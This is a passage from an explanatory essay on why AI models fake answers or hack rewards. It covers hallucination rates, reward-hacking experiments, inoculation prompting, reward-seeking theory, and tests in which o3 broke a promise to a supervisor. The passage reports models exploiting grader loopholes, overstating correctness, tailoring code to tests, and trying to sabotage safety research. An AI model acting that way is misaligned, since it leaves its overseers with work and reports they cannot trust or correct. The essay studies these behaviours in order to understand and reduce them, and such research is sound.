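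One proposed remedy lets the opponent assign a probability to each step instead of having to find the mistake. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the opponent gives each a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. The other debater can object that some of these estimates are too low, but then has to defend those steps, which is hard for a debater who can't tell which step is wrong.

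Small changes in the estimates have a large effect on the result. If each step in a 100-step argument has a 99.9% chance of being right instead of 99%, the chance that the whole argument holds rises from 37% to 90%. Few judges could tell whether a step deserves 99% or 99.9%. The remedy therefore suits arguments that are less sensitive to such small differences, such as those with several independent lines of evidence.

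### A race between two costs

According to one economic argument about AI, checking will become the main bottleneck. Models keep making work cheaper to produce, but checking it depends on people, whose time is limited. The amount of work anyone can safely use then depends on how much people can check. People will also be tempted to use unchecked work when they get the benefits and others bear some of the risk.

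curl and Knuth fit the first part of this argument well. In both cases, AI produced more reports than a few people could read. But the total amount of checking can grow while the amount needed for each useful result shrinks. If curl's team still spends between 1.5 and 12 hours on each report, the rise from 5% to 15% genuine reports cut the time spent checking per vulnerability by two-thirds. The team was busier because there were so many more reports, and because real vulnerabilities need fixing.

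Software can do some of the checking, so the assumption that only people can check is too strong. Lean checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in hours, and curl's automated tests check every proposed change first. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the critiques helped people find more flaws in about the same time. The argument is more convincing for judgements that nobody has automated, such as whether a bug matters or whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

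The evidence on unchecked work is weaker. Companies with a paid support contract could still get help from curl's developers during the July pause, but Stenberg reports that no new company signed up. Companies may have been happy to leave the risk to others, or they may have judged that a month without vulnerability reports would do little harm, which was correct as far as anyone knew in early August.

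## Why models differ on tasks with the same costs

The effort needed to produce or fake an answer can change over time, as it did with curl's security reports, but models can also behave very differently when that effort is the same. In October and November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis published figures on how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 11% and 4%.

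Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, so it doesn't depend directly on how much the model knows. Suppose two models each fail to get 600 of 1,000 questions right. The one with a 59% rate gives 354 wrong answers and declines to answer 246 times, while the one with a 4% rate gives 24 wrong answers and declines 576 times.

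A model that doesn't know a fact and can't look it up can't work out the correct answer, but it can write a plausible guess in a few words. Faking a correct answer is therefore much easier than producing one for all four models, at least if the reader doesn't know the answer either. Yet one of the models guesses about fifteen times as often as another.

Part of the difference may come from the settings. The figures for Astra and Opus 5.5 are from maximum effort, and Carbon's is from high effort. More reasoning can lead a model to an answer that seems worth trying, much as it helped GPT-5 mini notice that it could list labels in the train puzzles. The questions that a more knowledgeable model can't answer are also harder, which could make it either more or less aware of its ignorance. These factors seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

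### What developers can vary

The most obvious thing a developer can change is the reward for saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If wrong answers lose nothing, any guess is worth making. If they lose 1, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and if they lose 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. The cost ratio compares faking an answer with producing one, so it leaves out the option of not answering. A change in the reward made Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model answer "Unknown" far less often.

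On long tasks, the equivalent of "I don't know" is telling the user that you are stuck. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative 2026 essay, argues that training often fails to reward this. Many training tasks have no user to report to, so a model can get a reward only by trying until something passes. Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, for example by asking for changes to a file that doesn't exist. But a missing file takes only minutes to discover. If no task rewards a model for discovering after days of work that the job is impossible, it may learn to admit defeat only on short tasks. Even a model that started out admitting defeat on long tasks would stop, because it would never be rewarded for doing so.

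The essay also suggests that the companies that make training tasks don't agree on when a model should ask a question, refuse or change the plan. A model can't learn a consistent rule from inconsistent rewards, so it may learn to ignore the user and push on. This would help explain why Greenblatt sees so much misbehaviour and other people see so little, since their work may resemble different training tasks. The essay offers no direct evidence that the tasks differ in this way. Greenblatt's agents also often stopped early, which doesn't fit a habit of pushing on, although they too avoided saying they were stuck.

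Training data can teach a model to produce fakes even if it contains none. The same essay describes an experiment called *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Researchers told a model that it could tailor its code to incorrect tests, collected its answers to programming problems, and removed every answer that used this trick. They then trained a model on the remaining honest answers, without the instruction. After training, the model tailored its code to tests far more often than before. The reasoning behind the honest answers had presumably considered the trick, and the model learned to reason that way. A perfect check of the final code wouldn't have prevented this.

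Developers can also start training from a different AI model. In the three-strategy model described earlier, the starting mix of strategies determined how soon faking took over. Geodesic, which published that three-strategy model, now focuses on the state of an AI model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

### Good behaviour that spreads

If training on one task changes behaviour on others, a developer may be able to reduce faking on a task without changing its grader. OpenAI tested something close to this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward good behaviour. The conversations covered twelve domains, including health, law, education and engineering, and fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to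 correction.

In one task, a user writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a trial the assistant cited and asks whether it exists. The grading criteria reward the assistant for clearly withdrawing the claim and not inventing other citations.

The researchers compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. They used 53 tests that they hadn't used in training, on topics including deception, reward hacking and medical advice. The new model did better on 44 of the tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

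A narrower version of the experiment gives more direct evidence about carry-over. The researchers took the 5% entirely from conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. On one of these, which gave it coding tasks it couldn't solve honestly, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. The tests were as easy to cheat on as before, and the extra training had nothing to do with code.

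When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten main tests improved significantly, so the conversations themselves weren't responsible for the gains. The trained model refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9%, compared with 13.2%) and slightly more often in everyday chat (2.7%, compared with 1.5%), but refusals explain only some of the gains. When the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

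They also tried to undo the effect. A prompt to play a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. They then trained models to give bad medical advice, which lowered the average score on three tests unrelated to health by 0.10 points for the model with beneficial training and by 0.36 for the comparison model. This result is harder to interpret because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

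OpenAI hasn't released the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and repeated the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The same training had a much weaker effect on two other models. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

### Reward hacking that spreads

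Bad habits can also spread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes four training environments, each with a different loophole. In the first, a model could earn reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test. In the second, it could raise an automatic score by copying text. In the third, it could change the field that held its score. In the fourth, the reward depended on the model's own judgement of its answers, so it could earn more by overstating their correctness.

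The models often found and used the loopholes without being told about them. Their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or rose, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen nothing wrong. The tricks carried over to other environments in limited ways. A second model also learned them when the researchers trained it on the first model's answers. In several cases, tricks learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than tricks copied from another model.

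In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a wider spread of misbehaviour. As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise it, the researchers first trained models on texts containing facts about reward hacks, then on reinforcement learning tasks that the models could hack. The models reliably learned to hack the tasks and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. The texts probably made the hacks easier to discover, so the study is better evidence of what follows once a model hacks than of how often models hack.

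Anthropic's researchers also found that they could limit the spread with *inoculation prompting*, a method others had already named and tested on different tasks. The developer tells the model during training to misbehave in the way that the task rewards, which makes the model less likely to misbehave when that instruction is absent. The reward and the trick can stay the same, but the model is now following an instruction when it hacks, instead of defying one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

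The experiment with the filtered programs fits this explanation. The researchers allowed the trick while collecting answers, then removed the permission before training, so the model learned to consider the trick without being told it could. In both cases, what models carried over to other tasks depended on the instructions given with the rewarded answer.

Since tricks can spread, a few badly made tasks may affect a model's behaviour on many good ones, and even careful people make bad tasks. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its FrontierMath problems, although expert mathematicians had reviewed them. FrontierMath is meant for testing, not training. But if a developer trained a model on a problem with a wrong answer key, correct reasoning would go unrewarded, and the model could earn the reward only by luck or by getting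 around the grader.

### Why varied training may favour strategies that work everywhere

Training a model on more kinds of tasks, including some where its bad habits fail, works against tricks that suit only a few tasks. But it may encourage a more general approach, working out what the grader rewards and then doing that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests is reward hacking even if it never thinks about its reward, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

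In *Physics of RL*, a model approaches each task either by reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or by relying on its ordinary skill at that task, and the two approaches compete. Both improve with use, and both can eventually earn full reward. Whichever currently earns more becomes more common. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the ordinary skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves much faster. If the ordinary skill catches up early enough, training stops favouring reward-seeking.

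When a model trains on many tasks, progress on one also helps on others. Suppose each task passes on a tenth of its effect to every other task. With 101 tasks, reward-seeking then grows 11 times as fast on each task as it would if the model trained on that task alone. In the simulations, more kinds of tasks made reward-seeking more likely to win, even if it was rare at the start. Roughly ten times as many tasks could offset each tenfold reduction in its starting probability.

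This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward on average at first, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter pointed out that the second assumption is doubtful for skills like arithmetic, which are useful almost everywhere. Another noted that knowing what the grader rewards may not help a model much if it can't do the task. The result also assumes that ordinary skill doesn't help a reward-seeker earn reward. This is unrealistic, but dropping it would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

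Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more formal theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). They introduce a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several kinds of training. The theory predicts that making training more varied, while keeping the total amount the same, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking.

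The more kinds of tasks there are, the less practice a model gets at a habit that helps on only one of them. Suppose a developer splits 10,000 training steps evenly among the kinds. Such a habit gets 1,000 steps of practice if there are ten kinds, but only ten if there are a thousand. A strategy that helps on every kind gets 10,000 steps either way. Honesty could be such a strategy if every grader rewarded it, but if graders sometimes reward convincing errors, working out what they reward earns more reward than honesty does.

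### Testing which side a model takes

A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching them. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and those for the other implied the reverse.

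The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a training run that included no safety training. Each version promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then worked on a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference in percentage points |
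|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke the promise nearly 90% of the time even before it saw the documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, although the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

The researchers found the same trend with harmless preferences, such as which of two ways to write a loop in Python. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to whatever the documents described.

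To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The difference in favour of the grader averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This is further evidence that reward hacking can spread, because the test was about coding style and was unrelated to the hacks.

But the trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The replication attempt was one person's project during a course. The two training runs also differ in the starting model and probably in the amount and variety of training, so we can't tell which of these prevented the effect.

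Højmark and colleagues' results also make OpenAI's encouraging study harder to interpret. A reward-seeking model would do well on tests of honesty if it believed they rewarded honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 tests based on real users' conversations, which look less like tests. The new model did better on 14 of them, though the average gain was 3.6 points rather than 9.1. Researchers could test this further by giving their model false beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

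### Predicting from the whole mix of tasks

The cost ratio may predict some models' behaviour better than others'. A reward-seeker that knows its grader well should fake when it expects faking to earn more reward than an honest attempt, so its behaviour should follow the costs quite closely. It might be honest only on tasks where somebody checks. A model with a strong general habit of honesty might admit ignorance even where a guess would pass, and a habitual bluffer might bluff even where the check is good.

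Small experiments suggest that such habits depend on the whole course of training but are still predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each of 108 agents reached first. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted, so the agents didn't simply prefer whatever resembled their latest goal. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the training order could lead to quite different preferences.

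Brown and Young then used a model with only a few parameters to predict the agents' preferences from their training sequences. Its predictions were good, even for types of sequence it hadn't been fitted to. These agents are far simpler than language models and had no grader to fool, but the result suggests that knowing only the last task an agent trained on isn't enough to predict its preferences.

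Predicting how a language model will behave on one task requires knowing the whole mix of training tasks and the model the developer started with. The relevant factors include each task's cost ratio, how often the starting model already bluffs, how many tasks reward it for admitting failure, and how many have loopholes. Two developers could use the same grader on the same task and get different behaviour because their starting models or other training tasks differed.

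Outsiders usually can't see this mix. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* predicts that, given a representative 10% or 20% of a developer's training tasks, four to ten people could probably read the grading code and the models' reasoning and work out within a month or two why the models misbehave.
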